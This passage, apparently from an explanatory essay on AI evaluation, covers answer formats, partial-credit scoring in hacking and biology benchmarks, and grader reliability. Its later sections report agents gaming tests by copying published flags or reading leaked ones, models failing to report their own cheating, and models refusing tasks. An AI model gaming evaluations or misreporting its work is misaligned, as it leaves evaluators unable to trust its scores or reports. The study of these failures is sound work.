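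In another experiment the researchers replaced the right option with "none of the above" and compared each model's written reasoning with its final choice. The two disagreed in 50 per cent of cases, up from 18 per cent with the normal options. In one case the reasoning pointed to "forest", which was no longer on the list, and the model chose "home", losing a point although its reasoning was sound. A mismatch can also earn a point that the reasoning didn't justify. The 18 per cent figure doesn't separate these two kinds of mismatch, so it can't be used to estimate false credit.

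Training can widen the gap between a model's ability to choose a correct answer and its ability to produce one. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions, rewarding it for correct choices. On a set of university-level questions with pictures, its multiple-choice score rose from 51.6 to 56.4 per cent, while its score on the same kind of questions without options fell from 21.4 to 17.1 per cent. Much larger models may not behave this way, but the result is a reason to be careful about treating a rise in multiple-choice scores from one model to the next as a gain in ability.

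### Letting the model write its answer

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, which removes the multiple-choice options. The model sees only the question and writes an answer, and a second model compares that answer with a reference. The second model only has to identify that "Vientiane, in Laos" and "Vientiane" are the same answer. Without a reference, it would need knowledge of the subject to judge the answer.

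They tested the idea on hard maths problems, because a program can reliably check whether two mathematical expressions are equal. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered the problems in several formats. The researchers measured how well each way of scoring agreed with the program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| How the answer was scored | Agreement (π) |
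|---|---|
| Cloze: the most probable option, with options not shown | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Each option judged true or false on its own | 0.43 |
| Free answer, judged by DeepSeek v3 without a reference | 0.72 |
| Free answer, matched to a reference by a small Qwen3 model | 0.97 |
| Free answer, matched to a reference by DeepSeek v3 | 0.98 |

With ordinary multiple choice, 85 per cent of the errors gave the model credit for problems it got wrong when it had to write the answer. Judging each option separately put the model's accuracy at about 50 per cent, close to the 52 per cent from answer matching, but the two methods often disagreed about which problems the model could solve. The totals were close because false credit and missed credit happened to be about equal, as they are at the crossing point.

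People had to check answers written in ordinary language. They graded 800 responses from four models to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, often searching the web to do so. Recent models that compared each response with a reference answer agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Models that judged without a reference answer did worse, and in over 80 per cent of their errors they accepted a wrong answer.

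Changing the format also altered the models' rankings. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma-3 27B and a version of Llama 70B trained on another model's reasoning fell considerably, while several small commercial models, such as GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, climbed. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy dropped by over 20 per cent across models, and the best model scored 60 per cent. These scores come from mid-2025 models and are out of date, but they show that a multiple-choice ranking can mislead readers even about which model is ahead.

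Answer matching tends to narrow the material a test covers, because many questions depend on their options. Without options, a question such as "Which of these statements is true?" has several right answers. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of their questions, and those that remained were skewed towards science and maths. Liu and colleagues found that only 48.9 per cent of a sample of MMLU-Pro questions could be answered without options. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

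Answer matching is still answer-only scoring, so a mistaken argument that happens to end at the reference answer gets full credit.

### Biology tests in new formats

For the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, OpenAI rewrote 108 of the multiple-choice questions. Each describes a published procedure with a serious error added, along with the disappointing result, and the model has to say how to fix it. The original format let the model compare four suggested fixes, but in this version it has to find the error itself, which is closer to what a person with a failed experiment needs.

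OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) reports that every model in its comparison scored below the experts' 54 per cent on this version. On a separate set of 350 multiple-choice virology questions, every model scored above the experts' 22.1 per cent. The two tests use different questions and different kinds of expert score, so these results don't establish that models are better than experts at recognising answers but worse at producing them. The 54 per cent is a consensus score from a group of 19 scientists with doctorates, while the 22.1 per cent is the median expert's score. OpenAI doesn't give multiple-choice scores for the same 108 questions, so the effect of the format alone remains unknown.

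Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) make the comparison more directly in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They asked seven models 61 questions about which biological software would suit a given task, putting each question in both multiple-choice and open formats. The models picked from a list of 53 programs in the multiple-choice version and had to name one themselves in the open version. They could search the web in both.

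On the 32 questions that named a function without any wider context, such as generating protein structures, six of the seven models scored above 80 per cent with the list. All seven scored slightly lower without it, though many were still at or near 80 per cent. The gap is much smaller than in the experiments on WMDP-Bio, probably because the list contained only names and so offered few clues. If a single program was right, a blind guess would succeed about one time in 50. However, the graders of the open version also accepted suitable programs that weren't on the list, which made that version a little easier, so the gap may understate how much the list helped.

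The other 29 questions described a project with some potential for harm. Scores were lower than on the first set in both formats, and again generally higher with the list. Several commercial models often refused these questions, or a filter blocked the questions, and each refusal counted as a failure, so their scores don't show how much they know. Models that answered nearly everything also scored lower, but the two sets contain different questions, so it isn't clear whether the added context made the task harder.

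Naming the right program also takes much less skill than using it. When Lee and colleagues had the models run a published prediction program, they counted a run as successful only if the final number was correct to within 0.01. Several models succeeded often but not every time. In the failed runs that the researchers read, the models generally took a sensible approach, and many of these runs failed because of a single misstep or a small calculation error. The researchers think that a person checking the work, even one new to the program, might have caught many of these errors. If so, the strict score understates how much the models could help.

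SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test uses multiple-response questions about laboratory methods and failed experiments. In 2025, the leading model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on the first version. In November 2026, Reflection reported scores for 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the 107 questions of the July 2026 version that don't need images. GLM-5.2 led with 56.4 per cent, Inkling 1T scored 55.5 per cent, and Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 52 per cent. Experts scored 21.1 per cent. On a similar test about human pathogens, all 13 models scored between 48.3 and 61 per cent, and the median expert scored below 31 per cent.

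Luck can't explain much of the models' lead in this format, but all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates that lead. Under the assumptions used earlier for the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, Beam's 31-point lead over the experts would be about 13 points if each statement were scored separately. The format still tests recognition, because the model evaluates statements that a virologist has written. Someone whose experiment has failed doesn't normally have a list of possible explanations that is sure to include the right one.

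Models can beat experts without such a list, though. World-Class Biology, another test in Reflection's report, has models answer 96 questions about research problems in their own words. Beam scored 37.9 per cent and Kimi K3, the best of the 13 models, scored 47.9 per cent, while biologists with doctorates averaged below 14 per cent. Three language models graded the answers against an expert rubric, so the scores depend on how well the graders applied it. If the grading is roughly right, the format of the virology test doesn't fully explain the models' lead over experts there, and their low scores on the open-ended ProtocolQA must have some cause other than the missing options.

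## Studies that give credit for steps

Removing the answer options makes it harder for a model to pass by luck, but a model that does most of a long task correctly and gets the end wrong still scores zero. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) covers 81 papers on AI agents that carry out authorised attacks to find weaknesses in computer systems, and finds that most benchmarks in the field record only success or failure. Some groups have started to score the steps too. Their results show that models often complete some of the steps in tasks they fail, though it is harder to say how much that matters.

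### Hacking exercises in stages

Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, built DeepRed, a set of ten hacking exercises of low to moderate difficulty. They turned a published solution to each exercise into a list of checkpoints, such as recovering a password or gaining administrator rights. An agent earns a checkpoint by achieving the result, whichever tool it uses.

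In preliminary tests, no agent captured the final flag in any of the ten exercises, so flag-only scoring would have given every model a zero. In the main tests, GPT-5.1 Codex Max reached 35 per cent of the checkpoints on average and Nemotron-3 Nano reached 5 per cent. The other eight models reached between 12 and 22 per cent.

The two scores can differ for the same run. Suppose the bakery exercise has six checkpoints: find the website, find a staff login page that the home page doesn't link to, recover a staff password, log in, gain administrator rights, and open the file that contains the flag. In this invented run, an agent reaches the first four within 20 actions, then spends the rest of its 60 actions searching the staff member's folders, where the flag can't be. It scores 0 for the flag and 4 out of 6, or 67 per cent, for checkpoints. Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw real agents make this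 mistake, and saw most progress happen in the first 20 actions.

The 67 per cent depends partly on how the task is divided into checkpoints. If everything up to the login were one checkpoint, the same run would score 1 out of 3. If finding the login page were three checkpoints, it would score 6 out of 8. So the percentage doesn't measure the probability of success or how much work remains. An agent that takes a different route from the published solution could also miss checkpoints it doesn't need, although the researchers found no such cases when they graded transcripts by hand.

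DeepRed's agents also did best at the early stages, where they explored the target, and worst at later ones that needed planning or a change of approach. If the test is meant to measure whether a model can break into a computer unaided, a score of zero may be about right for all ten models. But flag-only scoring would have hidden the differences between them, since the best model reached seven times as many checkpoints as the worst. These results are weak evidence about the strongest models of early 2026, because the researchers set a price limit on the models and stopped every run after 60 actions.

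Cybench, an older set of 40 hacking challenges, has a version that splits them into 171 subtasks. Unlike DeepRed's checkpoints, the subtasks also guide the agent, because each one specifies what to look for next. An agent can earn the point for finding a hidden login page even if it would never have thought to look for one. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, gave models one attempt and five actions per subtask. A small model from the security company Alias Robotics, where Mayoral-Vilches works, solved 21.1 per cent of the subtasks, compared with 7.6 per cent for the open model it was built on. Scores on whole challenges might not have shown a difference between two such weak models.

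Scoring subtasks can still understate what models can do, though. Claude Opus 5.5 solved only 29.2 per cent of the subtasks under the same limits, about half as many as the company's largest model. That score probably reflects the five-action limit, or refusals, more than Opus 5.5's ability. Kolibri-1 scored 5.3 per cent, partly because the program that read its answers misread some of them.

The UK's AISI tests models on much longer attacks. One simulation, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a small, undefended company network, ending with the theft of data from a protected database. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 completes the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview does so in 6 of 10. AISI also plots the average number of steps each model completed, which reflects partial progress that the completion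 rate leaves out. With the same 30 per cent completion rate, GPT-5.5 would have averaged 9.6 steps if its seven failures had all ended before the first step, and 31.3 if they had all ended one step short.

The amount of partial credit also depends on the unit counted. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the same 32 steps into nine milestones, so a run that fails at the last step has completed 97 per cent of the steps but 89 per cent of the milestones.

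### What a rubric score above zero means

A biology study, *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026), found a much wider gap between the two kinds of score. The researchers gave AI agents raw data on which genes were active at each place in a slice of tissue. The agents had to answer 24 research questions, such as what distinguishes the parts of a tumour most closely related to its metastases. A program checked each final answer, which had to use terms from a fixed list. The researchers also wrote a rubric for each question, listing decisions that any sound analysis would have to get right, such as choosing the right comparison or avoiding a known trap. Four language models graded the agents' transcripts against the rubric.

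Of 792 runs, 47 (5.9 per cent) passed the final check. Of the 770 runs with valid scores from all four graders, 725 (94.2 per cent) had an average rubric score above zero.

The first figure counts runs with a completely correct answer, while the second counts runs that got anything right along the way, so the gap between them doesn't show that the final check missed real ability in nearly nine runs out of ten. In a school exam, the share of pupils with full marks would also be far below the share with more than zero, even if the marking was fair. The bar for the second figure is especially low because the score is an average across four graders, so a single point from one of them was enough.

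Runs that passed the final check averaged 72.2 per cent on the rubric, and runs that failed it averaged 45.8 per cent. If the graders are roughly right, a typical failed run contained a fair amount of good work, but clearly less than a successful one. The successful runs still missed more than a quarter of the rubric points on average, so either some of them reached the right answer by a poor route or sound work lost points under the rubric.

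Finding out whether a failed run contained the ability requires reading it. Diks and colleagues read 75 transcripts. Some agents had done most of the analysis but lost the point because they left out part of the answer or used a different name for the right term. A correct finding under the wrong name is clearly missed credit. Other agents did most of the analysis and then drew the wrong conclusion, which is harder to classify because the benchmark is meant to test whether agents draw the right one. In 37 of the transcripts, the agents made more fundamental mistakes. Twelve overlooked important information about the data, such as labels that the researchers had swapped on purpose, and ten compared the wrong groups. Zero looks like the right score for those runs. The researchers picked the 75 transcripts to cover a range of cases, so the proportions don't give a missed-credit rate for the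 whole set.

### When partial progress matters for danger

A failed run is less reassuring if the user can supply what the model lacked. In several of these benchmarks, the models lacked judgement. He et al. list PentestEval, which uses 346 tasks to test the stages of an attack separately. The average score was 0.41, and models did worst at deciding what to do.

*BioSecBench-Function* (Wang, Xu and colleagues) describes a similar failure. The benchmark gives credit only when an answer passes every required check. One task asks whether a new virus variant escapes a candidate antibody treatment so strongly that developers should drop the candidate. The measurements conflict, and the right answer is to wait for another experiment. Claude Opus 5 often named the missing experiment but rejected the antibody anyway, and it scored 0 out of 8. Its conclusion alone would have misled a reader, but an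 immunologist who read the reasoning would have learned which experiment to run.

As with the cheddar questions, the zero understates the help to an expert more than the help to a novice. But partial scores don't measure this help directly, because they show how far a model got alone, not what it would have done after a hint. In the bakery run, the useful experiment would be to tell the agent it needs administrator rights and see whether it can then finish. Cybench's subtasks come closer to this experiment because they give the agent a direction at every stage.

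Partial progress could also warn evaluators about the next model. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen recommend a "partially correct" grade partly because it can reveal that models are close to answering questions they still get wrong. AISI's other attack simulation, "Cooling Tower", shows why a warning would be useful. Evaluators who looked only at completions would have seen only failures until the newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. That version was an update to the same model, not a new release.

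It is unclear whether step scores would have predicted that success. In the spatial-biology benchmark, runs in the top tenth by rubric score passed the final check 34.2 per cent of the time, compared with 5.9 per cent of all runs. Models with higher rubric scores on a question also tended to pass it more often across repeated attempts, though the correlation was modest, at 0.36. In the middle of the range, pass rates showed no steady pattern. A very high partial score therefore seems to be a warning sign, while a moderate one is much less informative. But these comparisons cover only one generation of models. Neither Diks and colleagues nor Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested whether one model's partial score predicts its successor's success, which a forecast would need to know. If the last step is much harder than the others, as the chained-step arithmetic allows, progress could stall just before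 it.

In some tasks, one missing step makes the rest worthless, but an answer without that step could still score highly on a simple checklist. AISI allows for this when it grades laboratory instructions, one of the tasks that Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink designed in *Long-Form Tasks* to measure how useful models are to scientists. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the rubric has 10 points, and a score below 5 means that the instructions lack at least one essential component. AISI then had some of the instructions carried out in a laboratory to check that the scores matched what worked.

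The same publication reports that models up to October 2025 could find the pieces of DNA needed for a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to design the whole plasmid. A common error was joining the pieces in the wrong order. A molecular biologist might fix this quickly, but a novice would be left with nothing usable.

In a network attack, the intermediate steps can do harm by themselves. A stolen password is useful to an attacker who never reaches the database. Counting completed steps therefore comes closer to measuring danger for network attacks than for laboratory instructions followed by a beginner. But an average score can hide whether a model completes any attacks. A model that gets halfway through every attack scores 50 per cent, and so does a model that completes half of them and fails the rest at the start, but only the second model steals the data.

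### Checking the graders

Partial scores are reliable only if the grading is, and people rarely have time to grade every run. Al-Kaswan and colleagues' raters at first needed several hours per transcript, and later just under an hour. Most groups therefore use language models to grade the runs and check a sample of the grades against experts' grades.

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

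α = 1 − D(observed)/D(expected)

Here D(observed) is how much the graders disagree, and D(expected) is how much they would disagree if they gave out the same mix of grades at random. As with Scott's π, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Plain accuracy can be misleadingly high. If nine answers in ten are wrong, a grader that fails everything is 90 per cent accurate, but its alpha is about zero. Alpha can also treat confusing "correct" with "partially correct" as a smaller error than confusing "correct" with "incorrect". AISI's finished question sets typically reach an alpha between 0.75 and 0.90.

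An automatic grader can agree with experts often and still be biased, so AISI also compares the share of answers that each marks as correct, separately for answers from people and from each model. Uneven errors across models can put the wrong one ahead. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found no sign that graders favoured their own answers, but they warn that a grader that works well on a weak model's answers may fail on a stronger model's. Before AISI relies on automatic grades for a new model that is much more capable or from an unfamiliar family, experts typically grade 50 of its answers on each question set. AISI followed this in July 2025 with a statistical framework for assessing automatic graders.

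DeepRed's checkpoints did fairly well on such checks. Two people independently graded each of 60 transcripts, and alpha was 0.82. The automatic version uses one model to summarise the transcript and another to grade the summary. The best of twelve model pairs agreed with the human raters nearly as well as the raters agreed with each other (0.72 against 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two graders), though its score may be slightly too high because it was picked as the best. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, agreement was worse than chance whichever model did the grading. The researchers suspect that poor summaries lose or distort the evidence before the grader sees it.

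Grading how an agent worked is harder than grading what it achieved. *PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) had 13 models answer yes-or-no questions about three transcripts of an agent attacking a practice network. The best grader, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with a human expert on 85 per cent of the questions. Its F1 score, which balances wrongly passed and wrongly failed items, was 0.86 for questions about whether the agent had reached its objectives, but only 0.50 for questions about stealth and caution. GPT-4.1 scored 0.78 on objectives and 0.88 on stealth and caution. Three transcripts from one agent are weak evidence for comparing graders, and these models are now old, but a grader with good overall agreement can clearly still be poor at judging the process.

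Some of the errors gave agents too much credit. One rule put a certain account off limits, and several open models passed an agent because they found no sign of the account in a handful of its actions, without checking the other hundred or so. Other errors gave too little credit, as when Claude Sonnet 4 failed an agent for exploring the network too little, though the question was only whether it had repeated scans unnecessarily. More precise wording fixed some of these mistakes.

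Graders can also agree closely and still share a bias. In the spatial-biology benchmark, the average correlation between pairs of graders was 0.93. Yet the rubric scores ranked the models quite differently from the final check:

| Model | Runs that passed the final check | Average rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8 of 72 | about 63% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 of 72 | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 of 72 | about 63% |
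| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 of 72 | about 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 of 72 | about 56% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash passed the final check twice as often as GPT-5.4 but scored about 16 points lower on the rubric. After Diks and colleagues adjusted for the question and for whether the model passed, models' rubric scores still ranged from 26.8 points below the expected score to 11.6 points above it. The researchers suggest that a transcript's style and the model family affect the grades. All four graders were OpenAI or Anthropic models, and those companies' models received the highest scores.

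Some of the gap in rubric scores could reflect real differences in the models' work rather than favouritism. When Diks and colleagues read transcripts themselves, they found that OpenAI and Anthropic models most often failed at the final decision after substantial analysis, while Grok and Kimi models tended to do shallower work. Separating style from substance would take experts who grade the transcripts without knowing which model wrote them, or an experiment that rewrites the same analysis in different styles.

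### Reporting the outcome and the process separately

Results like these support an objection that Xuan and colleagues discuss in their paper on interactive evaluation, that task success is the only robust measure and process scores depend on someone's opinion of what good work looks like. A related worry is that models will learn to fill their transcripts with plans and self-corrections that please graders but don't improve the work.

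Xuan and colleagues reply that scoring only success is also a judgement, because it treats all successful runs as equivalent, including reckless or wasteful ones. They recommend reporting the outcome, the process and the risks separately, so that readers can see when an agent followed a good process but failed, or succeeded but behaved unsafely. They would base process scores on events that can be checked, to make the scores harder to game. For example, evaluators could cause a fault on purpose and see whether the agent repairs it, instead of giving the agent credit for saying it is being careful.

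The objection is stronger against some kinds of partial credit than others. Two people reading a transcript will usually agree on whether an agent logged in to the bakery's website. Judging whether an agent chose a sensible biological comparison takes expertise, and the model graders' scores for that kind of step were only loosely related to success. But easily checked milestones aren't always available. Diks and colleagues considered checking intermediate steps with a program, but found that specifying the steps risked giving away the intended solution. They kept the pass rate as the benchmark score and used the rubric only to diagnose what went wrong.

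## Reviews of how models solved hacking exercises

Partial credit shows how far an agent got before it failed. Transcripts can also show whether an agent that submitted the right flag solved the exercise. It could instead have copied a posted solution, found the flag in a file that the organisers forgot to delete, or remembered it from its training data.

### Tracing each flag to its source

For *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), Milner, Shao and colleagues built CTF-ABACUS, a tool that sorts flags by how the agent got them. They applied it to 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, at 240 challenges from four public benchmarks.

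The tool turns each transcript into an ordered list of steps, each consisting of an action and its result. A program finds where the flag first appears and notes whether it came from the test environment, an outside source or the agent's own reasoning. Finding the first exploit takes more judgement, so a language model does it. The model labels each step with a stage of an attack, such as gathering information, looking for weaknesses or exploiting one, and identifies the first step that actually exploits a flaw in the target. If the flag appears in the target's output after that step, the run counts as a genuine solve.

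If an agent gains administrator rights on the bakery's website at step 30 and opens the flag file at step 34, the tool counts the run as a genuine solve. If the agent had already seen the flag at step 5, in a leftover set-up file, the run wouldn't count, even if the agent later broke into the site. The tool doesn't compare runs with official solutions, so any real exploit counts, including one the organisers didn't intend. It also doesn't check whether the exploit led to the flag, only that it came first, so an agent that exploits one flaw and then finds an exposed flag by chance could still get credit for a genuine solve.

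The agents recovered 1,056 flags. They executed an attack before recovering 72.9 per cent of them, and worked out another 10.9 per cent through reasoning that human reviewers accepted. Of the remaining 171 flags (16.2 per cent), which had neither kind of support, 151 were exposed somewhere in the environment and only 17 came from the model's memory or an outside source. For these benchmarks, fixing exercises that expose their flags would therefore remove much more false credit than keeping models away from published solutions, although these agents had no built-in web search.

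Counting only executed attacks lowers the six models' scores by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points and changes their order. The correlation between the old and new rankings is 0.60, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. It ranges from −0.06 on exercises from the training site Hack The Box to 0.88 on Cybench. The size of the drop hardly depended on the model, so the order probably changed because the scores were close together to begin with. The new order is therefore not evidence that some models rely on shortcuts much more than others.

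The correction depended much more on the benchmark. The share of flags with no support was 8.6 per cent on CTFTiny, a small set of challenges, and 31.0 per cent on Cybench. Agents also recovered the fewest flags on Cybench, so a large share of the points scored on a hard test can still lack support.

Evaluators can't fix this just by deleting bad challenges. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, 40.3 per cent had some runs with an executed attack and some without, and only five exposed the flag to every model. There is also no easy way to find the bad runs. Milner and colleagues tried a detector that looks for suspicious keywords in the command that first revealed the flag. It picked out 29.0 per cent of the unsupported flags and 28.2 per cent of those that followed a real attack, so it couldn't tell the two apart. The same command can be part of a careful analysis or a lucky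 find, depending on what came before it.

### Is an executed attack the right requirement?

The labels seem fairly accurate. Security researchers judged 92 of the runs again without seeing the tool's verdicts. They agreed with 93.5 per cent of the runs it had labelled genuine solves and 86.7 per cent of those where it found that the flag came from the target without an exploit. The second figure probably rests on only about 15 runs. If the researchers were right in every disagreement, and the same rates held for all the flags, about 50 genuine solves would lose that label and about 20 other flags would gain it. The share of flags that followed an executed attack would then fall from 72.9 to about 70 per cent.

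How a review treats reasoning matters more. In 127 cases, a flag first appeared in the agent's reasoning, and people checked where it came from. They judged that the agent had soundly derived 115 of them and memorised nine. Of the other three, one was a guess, one leaked from the run's context and one had an unclear origin.

Some exercises test the ability to derive an answer soundly, such as by working out what a program does or breaking a cipher. An agent that can do this by reading and calculating doesn't need to attack anything. All six models derived the flag of one challenge, rev-76, in this way. On another, robust_cbc, all six found the flag exposed. A scoring rule that requires an executed attack gives all these runs zero, although the rev-76 runs are good evidence of ability and the robust_cbc runs are almost no evidence of it. Giving credit for derivations raises the share of supported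 flags to 83.8 per cent, which seems the better estimate if the target capability is solving this kind of problem by any sound method.

The budget, by contrast, makes scores understate what models can do. Any attempt that cost more than $3 in model fees counted as a failure, but a real attacker might spend a hundred times that on a valuable target. Reading an exposed flag probably costs less than carrying out a long attack in most cases, so the limit may also have cut off more genuine solves than shortcuts. We can't tell from the study whether the budget lowered the recovery rates more than shortcuts raised them.

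Some runs give little evidence of whether a model can solve the exercise. In one, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it had to examine, called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag anyway. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the website it had to attack, so it found the organisers' published solution and took the flag from there. Neither run should count as a success, but scoring them as failures would also be misleading, because neither model had a chance to try the exercise. Evaluators should repair the exercises and run them again.

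### Solutions on the internet

Most public benchmarks reuse challenges from old competitions, and competitors often publish their solutions. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) compared agents' results on 180 challenges from competitions held between 2017 and 2023 with their results in five live competitions in 2025. With three attempts per challenge, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved on average 14.4 per cent of the old challenges and 6.3 per cent of the live ones.

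Memorised solutions may account for over half of the score on old challenges, or the live challenges may have been harder. Competition ratings suggest that the two sets were about equally difficult, but these ratings are crude, and Lee, Bae and Yun call their analysis suggestive rather than conclusive. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets. All three are now old; newer models are more skilled, and published solutions have had more time to enter their training data.

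When the researchers added web search to one of their agents, its success rate on the old challenges rose from 12.59 to 24.07 per cent, or from 68 to 130 solves out of a possible 540 across the three models. In the logs they found 71 cases of what they call cheating. The agent copied a flag from an outside source in 63 of them and followed a published solution in the other 8. Copying could account for the whole gain of 62 solves, though some cases may involve the same challenge, and the agent might have solved some of the challenges without help.

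Lee, Bae and Yun also told two of the models, without web search, to use no "pre-trained knowledge" and to rely on their own reasoning. The number of solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. They take this as a sign that the models had been recalling solutions. That may be right, but taken literally, the instruction also forbids a model to use what it knows about computer security, so part of the drop could have come from suppressing the models' ability.

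In a larger experiment with a more careful instruction, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 medium-difficulty challenges from Cybench, with web search available (*Every Model Cheats*, 2026). Each model worked under three conditions: no rule about cheating, a plain ban on looking up the solution or reading the flag from the test's own files, and a stern warning that cheating meant automatic failure. A language model and a pattern-matching program checked every transcript, and people settled the disagreements.

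With no rule, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the challenges on average. But 78 of the 210 passes, or 37.1 per cent, showed signs of cheating. Without those passes, the average falls to 26.1 per cent.

Is 26.1 per cent the models' real ability? The other two conditions suggest that it isn't. When the researchers banned cheating, clean solves rose to 36.0 per cent, and with the stern warning they were at 34.4 per cent. The change was large for several of the models that had cheated most. These are the five whose scores fell by the largest proportion when the researchers removed suspect passes, with results out of 23:

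| Model | All passes, no rule | Clean passes, no rule | Clean passes, plain ban | Clean passes, stern warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 7 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Grok 4.20 | 5 | 2 | no valid run | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |

Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 11 of its 19 passes when no rule forbade it, then solved 20 challenges without cheating under the plain ban. Its original score of 19 was therefore about right, even though most of those passes were poor evidence of its ability. A reviewer who had counted the 11 passes as failures would have reported 8, less than half of what the model could do. Grok 4.20's raw score under the stern warning does look too high, because it cheated on three of the four challenges it passed.

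Each model tried each challenge only once per condition, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that a model's total can vary by about four challenges by chance. The changes for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 under the plain ban are larger than that. Across all the models, if the 34 to 36 per cent solved cleanly under the two rules is the best estimate of skill, the raw score was about 6 points too high and the score excluding suspect passes was about 9 points too low. Even the clean solves may overstate skill, since the challenges date from 2022 to 2024 and a model can remember a solution without looking it up.

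I think the explanation is that models often look up an answer when they can, whether or not they could have worked it out themselves.

### Attempts and successes

Published rates of cheating vary widely, partly because they count different things. In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported a review of CAISI's transcripts. They define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. At least 0.3 per cent of CAISI's Cybench runs succeeded because of cheating. The figure was 4.8 per cent on its version of CVE-Bench, where agents have to exploit known flaws in real software.

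In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, three language models read each transcript along with the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat. Each rated, from 1 to 10, its confidence that the transcript showed cheating, and CAISI reported the cases that averaged at least 5. People then checked every success.

Models tried to cheat far more often than they succeeded. Every model in one comparison tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench challenge, and some did so in most of their attempts, but CAISI found no case where a guess worked. Only o3 and GPT-5 cheated successfully on Cybench, by looking up solutions online.

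The rates that AISI published in July 2026 also measure attempts to cheat. Its hacking exercises limit what the agent may do, and it defines cheating as any step outside those limits that the agent takes as a shortcut to the goal. The Decoder reports that the share of runs with an attempt was 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Claude Mythos Preview. Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

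A language model counted the cheating attempts and may have missed some, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. The rates don't measure how much cheating raised the scores. Even if all of GPT-5.4's detected attempts had succeeded and AISI had given credit for every one, its score would have been at most 14.1 points too high. AISI has people review the transcripts before it publishes any capability results, and says that, as far as it knows, no model has cheated successfully in the results it reports. That is reassuring about the known kinds of cheating, but reviewers may have missed other kinds.

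| Review | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Cybench | Runs that succeeded because of cheating, out of all runs | at least 0.3% |
| CAISI, CVE-Bench | The same | at least 4.8% |
| AISI | Runs with an attempt to cheat, out of all runs | 7.8–14.1% |
| Milner and colleagues, four benchmarks | Flags with no attack or derivation behind them, out of all flags recovered | 16.2% |
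| Kouremetis and colleagues, Cybench | Passes with any sign of cheating, out of all passes, with no rule against it | 37.1% |

The large gap between the Cybench figures at the top and bottom of the table is partly due to different denominators, since 78 suspect passes are 37.1 per cent of the passes but only 15 per cent of all 506 runs. Kouremetis and colleagues also tested newer models with built-in search tools, and they count a pass as suspect if the agent searched for the name of the competition, even if the search didn't turn up a solution. CAISI counted only solutions that were due to cheating. Neither study forbade models to look up Cybench solutions, so the lack of such a rule can't explain much of the gap.

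Models don't reliably report their own cheating. When AISI asked them, they often failed to mention their attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87 per cent of the actions that AISI classed as cheating, so reviewers have to check what the agent did. This takes time, and cheating that reviewers can't separate from legitimate work may spoil a whole evaluation, as it nearly did when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

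Reviews also find cases where the score may understate a model's ability. AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025. One model refused the task in at least 30 per cent of its attempts, often by submitting an apology instead of the flag. The automatic scoring counted these refusals as failed attempts. AISI could not tell whether the model could have solved the tasks it refused. Several other models gave up partway and asked the user for help or more information, which a different prompt might have prevented.

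All of these rates describe models that have since been replaced, and cheating may be getting rarer. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) found confirmed cheating, on one set of software tasks, in 68 per cent of the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol passed and in none of those that GPT-6 Astra passed. I don't know of a similar comparison for hacking exercises.

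### Is a shortcut a capability?

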